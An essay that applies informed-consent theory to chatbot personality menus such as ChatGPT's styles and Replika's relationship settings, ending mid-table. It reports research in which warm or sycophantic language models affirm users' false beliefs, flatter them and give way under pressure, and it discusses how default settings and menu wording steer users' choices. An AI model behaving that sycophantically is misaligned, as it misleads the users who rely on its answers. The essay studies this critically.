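# Consent to an AI's relational style when the AI shapes the user's preferences

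## Choosing how an AI relates to you, and what counts as consent

Relational style is how an AI system treats its user, including how warm it sounds, how easily it agrees, how much it talks about itself, and whether it claims to be a friend. For most of the history of chatbots, developers chose this style, but several products now let users choose it from a menu. Making that choice looks a lot like consenting to the style. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for half a century about what counts as consent, but their answers mostly concern one decision about one procedure, such as an operation. A conversational style affects a person for months, and it may change what she wants, including how much she wants the style.

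The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems* distinguishes an AI system's personality (its human-like traits or character) from personalisation (the way it adapts to a particular user). Relational style draws on both. A user who picks a setting called Friendly has chosen a personality. If the chatbot remembers her break-up and asks about it a week later, it is also personalising. The paper warns that using memories this way can give people the false impression that the system understands and cares for them.

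### The menus

OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's style menu in November 2025, when it released its GPT-5.1 models. Fidji Simo, the company's CEO of applications, argued in a blog post, *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, that a single manner could no longer suit all of the product's more than 800 million users. Axios covered the post on 12 November in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The menu had eight entries: a default, plus Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical and Nerdy. Some were older presets under new names. Friendly had been Listener and Efficient had been Robot, as SD Times reported in *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*.

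On 19 December OpenAI added finer controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which users can set to more, less or default. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), the likely cause was an outcry earlier that year from users who found GPT-5 less friendly than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Nerdy style in March 2026, and by September the menu listed the default and six other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published in April, traces a rash of goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward used in training Nerdy. The style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. As these mentions increased in training samples that carried the Nerdy instructions, they increased at nearly the same relative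 rate in samples that did not. The goblins were mostly harmless, but people who had never picked Nerdy still got a little of it, because training a model for one style can change how it talks in the others.

A base style applies to every chat, including old ones. OpenAI says it guides only how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't change the model's abilities or safety rules. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that the recipient read an hour ago and hasn't answered. In the Efficient style, ChatGPT replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence" and can't conclude anything without more data. In the Friendly style, it starts with "Probably", adds that this is no moral failing, and suggests setting the thought aside for now. The two replies give much the same information, but only the Friendly one consoles the user. The warmth control makes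 a similar but smaller difference. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the warmer sample of job-interview advice opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one starts with company research.

A style can also change after a user chooses it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality more conversational in January 2026 and moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations onto newer models in March. In May it introduced another default model with more personalisation, which could increase people's reliance on the chatbot, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Someone who chose Friendly in November 2025 and never returned to the menu has since talked to several models under that name. She is probably unusual in having chosen a style at all. The controls were still available in October 2026, and Komando (2026), in *These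 settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, wrote that most people had never opened them. This is a columnist's impression, not based on data, but if it is roughly right, most users have the style that OpenAI picked.

Replika, a companion app, lets users choose the kind of relationship they have with the AI. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor, and every option except friend requires a paid subscription. New users can also let the relationship develop "organically", and Replika tells them that reacting to the AI's messages will help it learn how to hold a conversation with them. According to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, the character's moods depend on what the user says, how often the user gets in touch, and how many gifts or coins, bought inside the app, the user gives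 it. Setting ChatGPT to use fewer emoji and setting Replika to "romantic partner" are both style choices in the sense used here, but the person choosing is obviously agreeing to different things.

### What consent does, and what it takes

Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes consent as releasing someone from a duty they would otherwise owe the person consenting. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's consent lifts that duty for this surgeon and this operation. The philosopher Nir Eyal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that a person consents to an act under a certain description of it. A patient who agrees to a blood test for cholesterol has not thereby agreed to a pregnancy test, even though the blood is drawn the same way.

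The usual analysis of informed consent has five elements: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, accept these as parts of informed consent but deny that together they define it.

Competence is the ability to understand and decide. Young children lack it, and adults can lose it temporarily. Disclosure covers material information, which is whatever a reasonable person needs to decide among the alternatives. Eyal describes this as one of three legal standards in an earlier version (2011) of *Informed Consent*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The other two require disclosing what professionals in the field customarily mention, or what the particular patient would find pertinent. The professional standard is of little help with chatbots because the field is too young to have settled customs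 about what to tell people before they choose a chatbot's personality.

Understanding is a separate element because people can hear a disclosure without taking it in. Participants in medical trials often don't understand that a trial's purpose is to produce knowledge and that it may not benefit their own health. Researchers call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. A user who takes an AI's warm manner as a sign of personal regard would be making a similar mistake about the purpose of the exchange.

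Consent given under threat isn't voluntary. Many bioethicists think the same is true of consent given in response to offers so alluring that they cloud a person's judgement. Eyal leaves open how much emotional manipulation is compatible with voluntary consent. That question is awkward for an AI with a warm style, since the style is designed to affect the user's emotions.

Consent itself means authorising something, not just going along with it. Doctors have not always seen it that way. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26% of American physicians connected informed consent with a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9% with the patient making a choice. Most of them seem to have thought of it as giving patients information.

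Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two concepts of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and without controlling influence from others. The other is institutionally effective consent, which is whatever approval satisfies the rules of a hospital, agency or court. A person can give either without the other. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may authorise a treatment autonomously but lack the legal power to consent to it, while an adult who signs an unread form has usually given effective consent and may have authorised very little. Choosing "Friendly" as an AI's style could easily be effective consent under a company's terms of service, but it is harder to say whether it is ever autonomous authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp also considered whether a choice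 must be authentic, in the sense that the person reflectively accepts the motives behind it. Their later definition doesn't require this, which matters when the motive itself is in doubt.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer thought autonomous authorisation asks for too much. Their paper *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) proposes a fair-transaction view instead, on which consent is valid when a person gives it in fair circumstances and the party seeking it behaves fairly. Fairness usually requires giving people a proper chance to understand, but valid consent doesn't require that they understand. Eyal illustrates the difference with a patient who doesn't bother to follow a doctor's simple explanation, though she could if she tried. Her consent fails if it must be autonomous authorisation, but on the fair-transaction view the doctor has done his part and may go ahead.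 Miller and Wertheimer add that researchers need fair notice of when consent counts, which they cannot have if it depends on what is going on in someone else's head, and that there are reasonable limits to how far they must go to secure understanding.

The standard reply is that a doctor who notices a misunderstanding should explain again, however good the first explanation was. The reply is strong, but the fair-transaction view can accommodate much of it, because it seems unfair to proceed when you know the other person is confused.

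The fair-transaction view is appealing for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because a company can't check what each user has understood but can control its own behavior. The view is also more demanding than it first appears. If a developer has evidence that a style makes people rely on the product, and its menu describes that style as a matter of taste, the transaction starts to look unfair regardless of what the user understood.

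Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, holds that ignorance and false belief can undermine a person's consent without undermining her autonomy. If he's right, a user can choose a warm style fully autonomously and still not have consented to effects she didn't know about.

### What a style choice could authorise

A person consents to an act under a particular description, so it matters what someone who picks Friendly has agreed to. On the narrowest reading, she has agreed to a kind tone in this chat. On a broader reading, she has agreed to be treated that way in every conversation for as long as the setting stays on, including conversations about subjects that hadn't come up when she chose. On the widest reading, she has also agreed to let the AI influence her future preferences, so if months of warmth leave her wanting more of it, or liking bluntness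 less, she consented to that too.

OpenAI's description of Friendly begins "Warm and chatty". A user who chooses the setting on that basis clearly consents to a tone, and probably to a lasting manner if they know that the setting persists. It is much harder to argue that they also consent to an influence on what they will want in the future. People can consent to having their wants changed, as when they enter therapy for a gambling habit or take a course on opera in the hope of coming to enjoy it. But Friendly, unlike the therapy or the course, isn't advertised as a way to change the user.

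Simo's post shows that OpenAI had considered this. She describes a balance between what people say they want in the moment and what they want from AI over time. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would be a bad idea. She also warns that some people may become attached to the models at the expense of their real relationships, though she says OpenAI's research shows such cases are extremely rare.

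A much simpler, deflationary view is that none of this needs consent. On this view, a tone setting is like a font, so people pick the one they like, and asking for informed consent to it is a category mistake. There are good reasons for this view. If consent works by releasing others from duties, it isn't needed here, because nobody has a duty not to sound friendly. Shop assistants and radio presenters adopt a manner without asking anyone. Eyal limits the consent requirement to substantial, nontrivial interventions, and he notes that a doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk may need no consent, though an intimate examination certainly does. US rules waive the information requirement for some minimal-risk research. People also click through so many consent screens already that adding one for an emoji preference would only train them to pay less attention.

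The deflationary view is surely right about emoji and headers. Extending it to warmth or a simulated friendship requires several more assumptions. One is that the style doesn't change the substance of answers, so a user who picks warmth gets the same advice in kinder words. Another is that the style leaves the user more or less unchanged, as a font does. A third is that switching back is as easy, emotionally and practically, after three months as it was on the first day. The last is that the style doesn't work by giving the user a false impression, such as that someone on the other end has missed her.

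Most of these are empirical claims, and any of them could be true of one style and false of another. OpenAI's assurance that each style has the same capabilities doesn't settle them, because it concerns what the model can do, and the worry is about what it will tell a person who wants reassurance. The last condition is hard for Replika's romantic setting to meet, because the setting exists to simulate a bond. Many users presumably know that the bond is simulated, but a defence based on that knowledge relies on their understanding, which is an element of consent, and no longer on the comparison with fonts.

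### When the choice helps to make the preference

Much else depends on the condition that a style leaves the user as it found her. An endogenous preference is partly produced by the thing, system or institution it is about. A taste for a brand that grew out of its advertising is endogenous, and so is a fondness for the food one's school served. Much of economics takes preferences as given and treats choices as evidence of them, so that buying an apple is evidence that the buyer preferred it. Product designers often make the same inference when they conclude that users want warmth because they keep the warm setting.

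The trouble shows up once time comes in. Suppose that what a person wants on day 90 depends on what she wanted on day 1, on the style she has been using, and on everything else that has happened to her:

P₉₀ = f(P₁, S, E)

Here P stands for her preferences, S for the style and E for the rest of her life. If S doesn't affect P, her choice on day 90 is straightforward evidence about whether the style suits her. If S does affect P, we can't tell from her choice alone whether the style suited her all along, changed her until it did, or did some of both.

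This doesn't make endogenous preferences fake or bad. Something shaped nearly every taste an adult has, and part of what S does may be ordinary learning, since a person who spends three months with a chatty assistant will learn things about chatty assistants that she couldn't learn from a menu of options. But it does damage the practice of consent. Consent matters largely because it lets a person's own will settle how others may treat her, and her choice is normally the best evidence of that will. If one party to an arrangement has helped form the will that approves it, the approval is weaker evidence than it looks, even when it is sincere.

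Mira, a hypothetical user, installs an AI assistant and is shown a list of styles on day 1. She reads the one-line descriptions and, after about ten seconds, picks a warm style because it sounds pleasant. Over the next weeks she talks to the assistant most evenings, at first about work and later about almost everything. By day 90, the neutral style seems cold to her. When a message asks that day whether she'd like to keep her current style, she says yes at once and means it.

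When she first chose the style on day 1, it had not yet influenced her, but she had little idea of what she was choosing. By the time she reaffirmed her choice on day 90, she knew the style very well, but she may have liked it partly because she had spent three months with it. Both decisions would count as effective consent under any ordinary terms of service. If she authorised only a tone, both probably count as autonomous authorisation too. We can't apply the fair-transaction view without knowing what the company knew about the style's effects when it asked her, and how it asked.

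Suppose Mira had tapped the neutral style on day 1 instead, for no better reason. After the same three months with a brisk, courteous assistant, she might well have confirmed that style just as quickly on day 90, and found the warm one cloying. If both stories are plausible, the company learns more from her yes on day 90 about which style she has been using than about which one she would have wanted.

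## How set-up screens, labels and defaults steer the choice

Mira spent about ten seconds on her first choice, so nearly everything she knew about the warm style came from the set-up screen. The company had already decided which styles to list, what to call them, which one to make the default and how much to explain. Behavioural scientists call decisions like these choice architecture. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts what people pick without removing any option.

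### The wording of the menu

A careful ChatGPT user would read OpenAI's help pages before choosing a style. On the page about the finer controls, OpenAI tells users that they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". The vibe includes brevity, tone, formatting and emoji, which puts warmth in the same category as bullet points. According to OpenAI, more warmth makes ChatGPT sound "more sincere and kind", while less warmth makes it more emotionally neutral, with "the same response length and completeness". OpenAI gives that assurance only for the cooler setting, probably just to reassure people that cooler answers won't be shorter. But a user who reads both descriptions isn't told whether more warmth would change the length or completeness of the answers.

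On its page about base styles, OpenAI also recommends each style for particular uses. It recommends Friendly for "Decision support, personal reflection, and planning", and Candid for decisions "where sugarcoating would get in the way". These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the idea that a style is only a tone. If Candid avoids sugarcoating, some other style presumably doesn't, but OpenAI doesn't say which. A user facing a hard decision who reads the page quickly could reasonably conclude that she should choose Friendly.

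The names of the styles also affect the choice. Someone who would never choose a style called Robot might happily choose one called Efficient, the name that replaced it. The two names suggest different things, and OpenAI may also have changed the instructions behind them.

OpenAI describes the default style as "clear and neutral", but in its own samples the default answers a request for a space game with "one-file space romp coming right up" and a rocket emoji. Users ask for more or less warmth relative to the default, so OpenAI sets their starting point and can change it, as it did when it made the default more conversational in January 2026.

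The menu has no control for how readily ChatGPT disagrees with the user. Candid comes closest, but it is a whole personality, not a separate setting. A user who wants a kind tone and firm corrections has to write her own instructions. Keeping the menu short is reasonable because, according to Simo, OpenAI's research found that many people prefer simple, guided control to a long list of settings. But OpenAI still had to choose which settings to include, and it included one for emoji but none for disagreement.

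### Whether warmth changes the answers

Researchers can test the claim that only the vibe changes, at least on other models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started from the fact that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies. They suspected that language models, which learn from human writing, would do something similar. They cite OpenAI's personality page among recent efforts that implicitly assume a style can change without affecting anything more basic.

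Researchers took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from the small open model Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions with checkable answers, on trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

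The warm models made more mistakes than the original models in all four areas. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, and the original error rates were between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages in its results, so 7.43 is the safer figure to use.

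The gap grew when questions included the user's feelings or beliefs. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief, it was 11 points higher. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

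Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold. Those models did about as well as the originals, and one did somewhat better. Answer length didn't explain the result either. Warm replies were shorter, but a rise of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length.

The result most directly relevant to OpenAI's wording is that the warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points for Llama-8b on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So a company could truthfully say that its warm style has the same capabilities and follows the same safety rules, even if that style is more likely to tell a sad user that she's right when she's wrong. OpenAI's sample replies wouldn't reveal this difference, because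 the user doesn't state a false belief in any of them.

It is unclear how far this applies to Friendly. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same downside. They also acknowledge that messages may rarely mix feelings with factual questions. When they only instructed models to be warm, which is closer to what a menu setting might do, the effect was smaller and less consistent, though it still reached 14 points for one model when users stated wrong beliefs. But a style can involve more than an instruction, since OpenAI's account of the goblins showed that the company had also rewarded the Nerdy style in training.

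Extra errors would matter less if users caught them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) held a chatbot's accuracy fixed to study whether users caught its errors. Their 199 participants each answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot supplied an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants got the answers in a neutral style, while the others got the same answers in a warm style that began with "Amazing question!" and used emoji. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

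When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about double the odds of choosing its answer (p = .030). But warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right or whether they checked. These results are compatible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

This evidence is modest because it comes from one short session, and the p-value is not far below the usual .05 cut-off in a study that ran many tests. Warmth had no significant effect on agreement across right and wrong answers combined (p = .077). Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did.

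Yazan and colleagues also asked people to rate the chatbot's warmth on a seven-point scale. The warm version averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, so people found even the neutral version fairly warm. A user who keeps a default labelled "neutral" may be getting more warmth than the label suggests.

"Adjust the vibe" is probably a fair description of what the emoji setting does, but whether it fairly describes the warmth setting is an open empirical question, and some evidence suggests it doesn't.

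### How much defaults matter

A default is the option a person gets by making no choice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pools 58 studies with 73,675 participants and puts the average effect of defaults at d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The results varied a lot. In most studies the default made people more likely to choose the preset option, but in several it had no significant effect, and in two it made them less likely to choose it. A set of 14 results in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives d = 0.58, with a much wider interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

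These numbers may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The debate over this publication bias has mostly concerned nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues pooled over 200 studies with more than 440 effect sizes, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. They judged the publication bias to be moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a different correction and found no evidence of an effect (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*). Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also interpreted the data very differently from Mertens and colleagues (*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*). Bakdash and Marusich (2022) added that the effects varied too much, and too unevenly, for the average to be representative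 (*Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*).

Later work has mostly supported the critics. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The effect was small and positive, but became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

Another way to deal with the bias is to look at trials whose results are all on record. DellaVigna and Linos did this with 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments and other public bodies. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in academic journals had raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

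Defaults could still have a sizeable effect even if the average for all kinds of nudges is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that there is no chance that hundreds of such different studies share one effect size. The blog Data Colada examines several of the studies behind the 0.43 average and goes further, arguing that the average is meaningless. But the default studies appeared in the same journals, so the 0.68 for defaults is probably an overestimate too.

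None of these studies measured defaults for AI style settings, so the size of the effect there is still a guess. In *Framing the Default*, Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) tested defaults and wording together on 1,072 people, but used hypothetical decisions about work and health. A developer could measure the effect directly by randomly giving new users a warm or a neutral default and publishing how many keep it.

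ChatGPT's default also differs from a ticked box on a form, because a user sees the alternatives only if she opens her profile, goes to Personalization and finds a drop-down list. If Komando is right that most people have never opened these controls, many of them never faced a choice, so they didn't keep the default out of inertia. They haven't intentionally permitted a style, so they haven't autonomously authorised one, however much they like it. A set-up screen with the warm style already ticked would be harder to judge, because a user who taps "Continue" might be agreeing to that style or might just want to get into the app.

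### One menu in two wordings

Mira picked her style from a list, so her consent depends more on the wording than on the default. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in a different but equivalent way. In the usual example, a patient agrees to an operation described as having a 90% survival rate but would have refused it if told it had a 10% mortality rate. The evidence for framing effects is stronger than the evidence for nudges in general. Gelinas (2015) notes in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* that researchers have replicated studies of such cases dozens of times.

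Suppose the line under the warm style on Mira's menu reads, "Nine in ten people who try this style keep it." The company could have stated the same fact as "One in ten people who try this style give it up." Mira taps the warm style after reading the first line, but she would have tapped the neutral style if she had read the second instead.

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, would say that Mira's tap can't determine whether the company may go ahead. He starts from the idea that people waive a right by consenting to an act under a morally relevant description of it. Mira consents under the first line, but she would refuse under the second, which is just as informative and relevant. So there are equally good grounds for saying that she waived her right and that she kept it.

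Hanna considers two solutions. The first is that her consent is valid as long as she has enough information. He objects that this considers only the amount of information and ignores other things that affect a choice. The second is to ask what she would choose in some hypothetical situation, which he also thinks is of little use.

Hanna's view denies the company a consent it would like to have. But if Mira had read the second line and tapped neutral, that choice would have been just as unstable and would count for just as little. Hanna concludes that we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights in the way people suppose. It would still be unclear which style is good for Mira, and someone else may end up deciding that.

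Gelinas denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice is enough to invalidate consent. He points out that "insufficiently informed" can mean either that nobody described the act adequately or that the person didn't understand what she needed to. The fact that Mira would have chosen differently under other wording doesn't by itself establish either. But he allows that negative wording may not be adequate on its own if it regularly causes subtle misunderstandings and the party seeking consent knows this. For example, someone who reads that one in ten people give up the warm style might imagine that something bad happened to those who did.

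In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director defends framing more broadly. Director argues that a frame doesn't deceive anyone, because it contains the same information as its alternative, and that a seller doesn't have to explain why he chose it. On this view, a sale is still valid if the seller says that 90% of his couches last more than five years because he knows this sells better than saying that 10% don't.

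Director replies to Hanna that people consent for trivial reasons all the time. A diner might order the salad special because the waiter happened to mention it. It would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to serve it because she would have ordered steak if he had mentioned that instead. Director considers it paternalistic to say that wording ought not to affect a choice and that consent fails when it does, since competent adults have a right to be irrational without interference.

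So for Director, Mira's consent is valid under either line, even if the company chose the wording to get more people to pick warm. Any complaint would have to be that the style harms her. Part of this argument fits medical decisions better than a menu choice, though. Director thinks that some frame is unavoidable and that a doctor should choose one that leads the patient to what she wants. Director concedes that, on one theory of autonomy, steering her away from what she wants would undermine her consent. Most surgical patients want to live, so the doctor knows roughly where to steer. But on day 1 Mira has no settled wishes about chatbot styles, and she is partly working them out from the menu.

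Shlomo Cohen argues that doctors may use framing as a nudge, at least sometimes, if the patient benefits. In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang sets out several of Cohen's arguments. One is that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and framing is neither. Another is that the preference a patient expresses is her actual one, even if a frame produced it, while the refusal she would have given under another frame is only hypothetical.

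Cohen's view would let the company show Mira the favourable line if the warm style is good for her, but that is a lot to assume. A doctor has a duty to act for the patient's good and usually has some idea of what it is. The company may profit when Mira talks to the assistant more, and on day 1 it can't know whether she will ask about recipes or about her health in a bad week. If the results of Ibrahim and colleagues carry over to its product, she should trust a warm style least in that bad week.

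Chwang thinks that Hanna takes framing too seriously and Cohen doesn't take it seriously enough. He compares framing with ignorance, which only sometimes invalidates consent. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, even if they wouldn't have bought it had they known. The purchase can also be valid if the seller says that 90% of riders are satisfied and the buyer would have walked away on hearing that 10% are dissatisfied. Surgery is different because the stakes are usually higher and doctors know a great deal that patients can't easily find out. Chwang argues that framing invalidates consent in cases where ignorance would.

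He can therefore answer both of Cohen's arguments. A patient who agrees to surgery in ignorance has also given actual consent, but that doesn't make it good consent. Someone can exploit a drunk person's agreeableness without coercing or deceiving her, so coercion and deception can't be the only things that matter.

Chwang's view seems the best fit for a style menu because it lets the answer depend on what Mira is choosing. Picking an emoji setting is like buying a bicycle, and the wording hardly matters. Picking a warm style for an assistant she'll consult most evenings about her work and health is somewhat more like surgery. The stakes are higher, and the developer can compare error rates across styles, which no user can do. The comparison to surgery is only partial, because she can change the style later.

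Where framing does matter, Chwang rejects Faden and Beauchamp's solution of giving people both descriptions, because people may cling to whichever they read first. A pie chart wouldn't solve the problem either, because it is another frame, and some people will pay more attention to a red slice than a blue one. He wants to remove the framing effect, so that Mira would make the same choice whichever line she read. One method is to explain framing effects to her. Another is to have her list the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing, which eliminated framing effects in medical decisions in one study.

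Director doubts that such debiasing works. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, gives this doubt some support, reporting that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when someone tells them about it. That finding concerns nudges in general, though, and listing pros and cons requires more of a person than reading a warning. If people remain susceptible even after debiasing, Chwang says that a good-faith effort may be enough, depending on what consent is for. The autonomous authorisation and fair-transaction views disagree on that same question.

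### Leaving something out

The two lines on Mira's menu are equivalent, and neither mentions accuracy. Suppose the company had tested its warm style and found that it made more mistakes than the neutral one, especially when users were sad. Adding a sentence about this would give users new information rather than a third framing of the same fact, and leaving it out would be a failure of disclosure.

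Neither side's argument in the framing debate would excuse leaving out a known risk. Hanna holds that consent is insufficiently informed if the person would refuse under a *more* informative description. Director's defence depends on the claim that a frame withholds nothing, and Chwang counts ignorance of important facts as a defect wherever informed consent is necessary. Even Cohen's more permissive view assumes that the doctor hasn't deceived the patient. William Simkulet regards framing as a kind of rational persuasion because it can help patients understand their options. *Physicians’ framing and recommendations* (2018) replies that framing may still be a nudge and may violate informed consent.

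A company could compare its menu to a bicycle sale, which is valid even if the seller doesn't warn the customer about head injuries. This is a reasonable defence of a menu that only lists styles. It is weaker if the company also tells users on the menu that they keep the same capabilities whichever style they choose, because a reader may well take that to mean the assistant will be just as ready to correct her.

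The reasonable-person standard of disclosure doesn't require a table of error rates for an emoji setting. But someone who picks Friendly for decision support, a use OpenAI suggests, would want to know whether it agrees with her mistakes more often than the default does. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test Friendly, so their results don't show that it does. OpenAI is in a much better position than its users to find out.

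## What people choose after trying several styles

An obvious remedy for a misleading menu is to let people try the styles before they choose. Mira could describe the same problem to three assistants, read their replies and pick the one she liked. She wouldn't have to guess what "warm" means from a one-line description, and a slogan about how many users keep the style would influence her less. A short trial also seems to avoid most of the problem of endogenous preferences, because no style has had months to change what she wants.

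### Three unlabelled chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to this, the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, published in May. The team included the researchers who had trained models to be warm, but this time they varied agreement and kept the tone the same. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To produce it, they instructed GPT-4o to affirm the user's views and reasoning. A neutral version gave several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging version questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Because language models tend to agree anyway, the neutral version needed a second pass to remove validating language.

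In Study 5, 500 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They discussed it with all three chatbots, labeled only as Models A, B and C, for three turns each in random order. Then they chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. The topic made no significant difference, and people were not significantly more likely to choose the chatbot they had talked to first (p = .81).

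People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But all three groups were about equally likely to give "most useful advice" as a reason (p = .14), and people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to give "most objective advice".

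Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles doesn't reduce the preference for sycophancy, and that style menus alone are unlikely to protect users. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because nobody chose from written descriptions, and without that comparison we can't know whether trying the chatbots moved people towards the sycophantic one or away from it. The test for order effects is also narrow. It would miss an effect where a neutral reply seems colder straight after a sycophantic one, which might happen even if people don't favour the first chatbot they meet. Still, a clear majority chose the sycophantic chatbot just after trying the alternatives, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that sampling would put people off it.

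### Whether people notice the agreement

Whether these participants consented depends partly on what they thought they were choosing. The label "Model B" gives them no information about the model's style, and "the one that understood me best" describes it differently from "the one that agreed with whatever I said".

Outsiders can easily tell a flattering chatbot from a challenging one. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read other users' conversations with a chatbot that had been instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Readers rated the flattering version as more sycophantic, by 2.32 standard deviations in one sample and 1.57 in the next.

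Sycophancy seems harder to recognize from inside the conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and half said they noticed no difference. One participant blamed their own uninformed questions for how badly the sycophantic chatbot had gone. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people's written reflections described the AI as objective or unbiased 7% of the time when it was sycophantic and 8% when it wasn't, which was not a significant difference.

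Comparison does help some people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who put the same prompt to other chatbots, or pretended to be a second person, and caught ChatGPT flattering them. This supports trying several styles, though people who discuss sycophancy are presumably more alert to it than most.

What people notice may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. In Rehani and colleagues' study, readers who found a chatbot obsequious (eager to please and full of flattery) trusted it less and were less inclined to use it. Readers who found it enthusiastic tended to trust it more and be more inclined to use it. Uncritical agreement had no clear relation to either measure, but readers who saw more of it also tended to find the chatbot more empathetic. These are correlations among onlookers' ratings, so they only hint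 at what a user would do. If the same pattern holds for users, a trial would help Mira reject an assistant that flatters her too much, but not one that agrees with her uncritically.

### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) tested whether people approve of the more reliable assistant. The study gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, while the hard-sycophantic persona agreed even when it had doubts and backed down if the user pushed. The baseline persona had no special instructions.

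All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on a standard knowledge test. Then a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept wrong answers to a different set of questions. The objective persona got 81.9% right in the end, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. As with the warm models, similar test scores went with very different behaviour under pressure. The baseline also favoured the user's stated view on three sets of contested questions, matching it between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, whereas an impartial model would match it about 50% of the time.

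Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, each with a single persona. People rated it on five-point scales:

| Average rating | Objective persona | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the user's view | 3.66 | 4.47 (hard-sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (baseline) |
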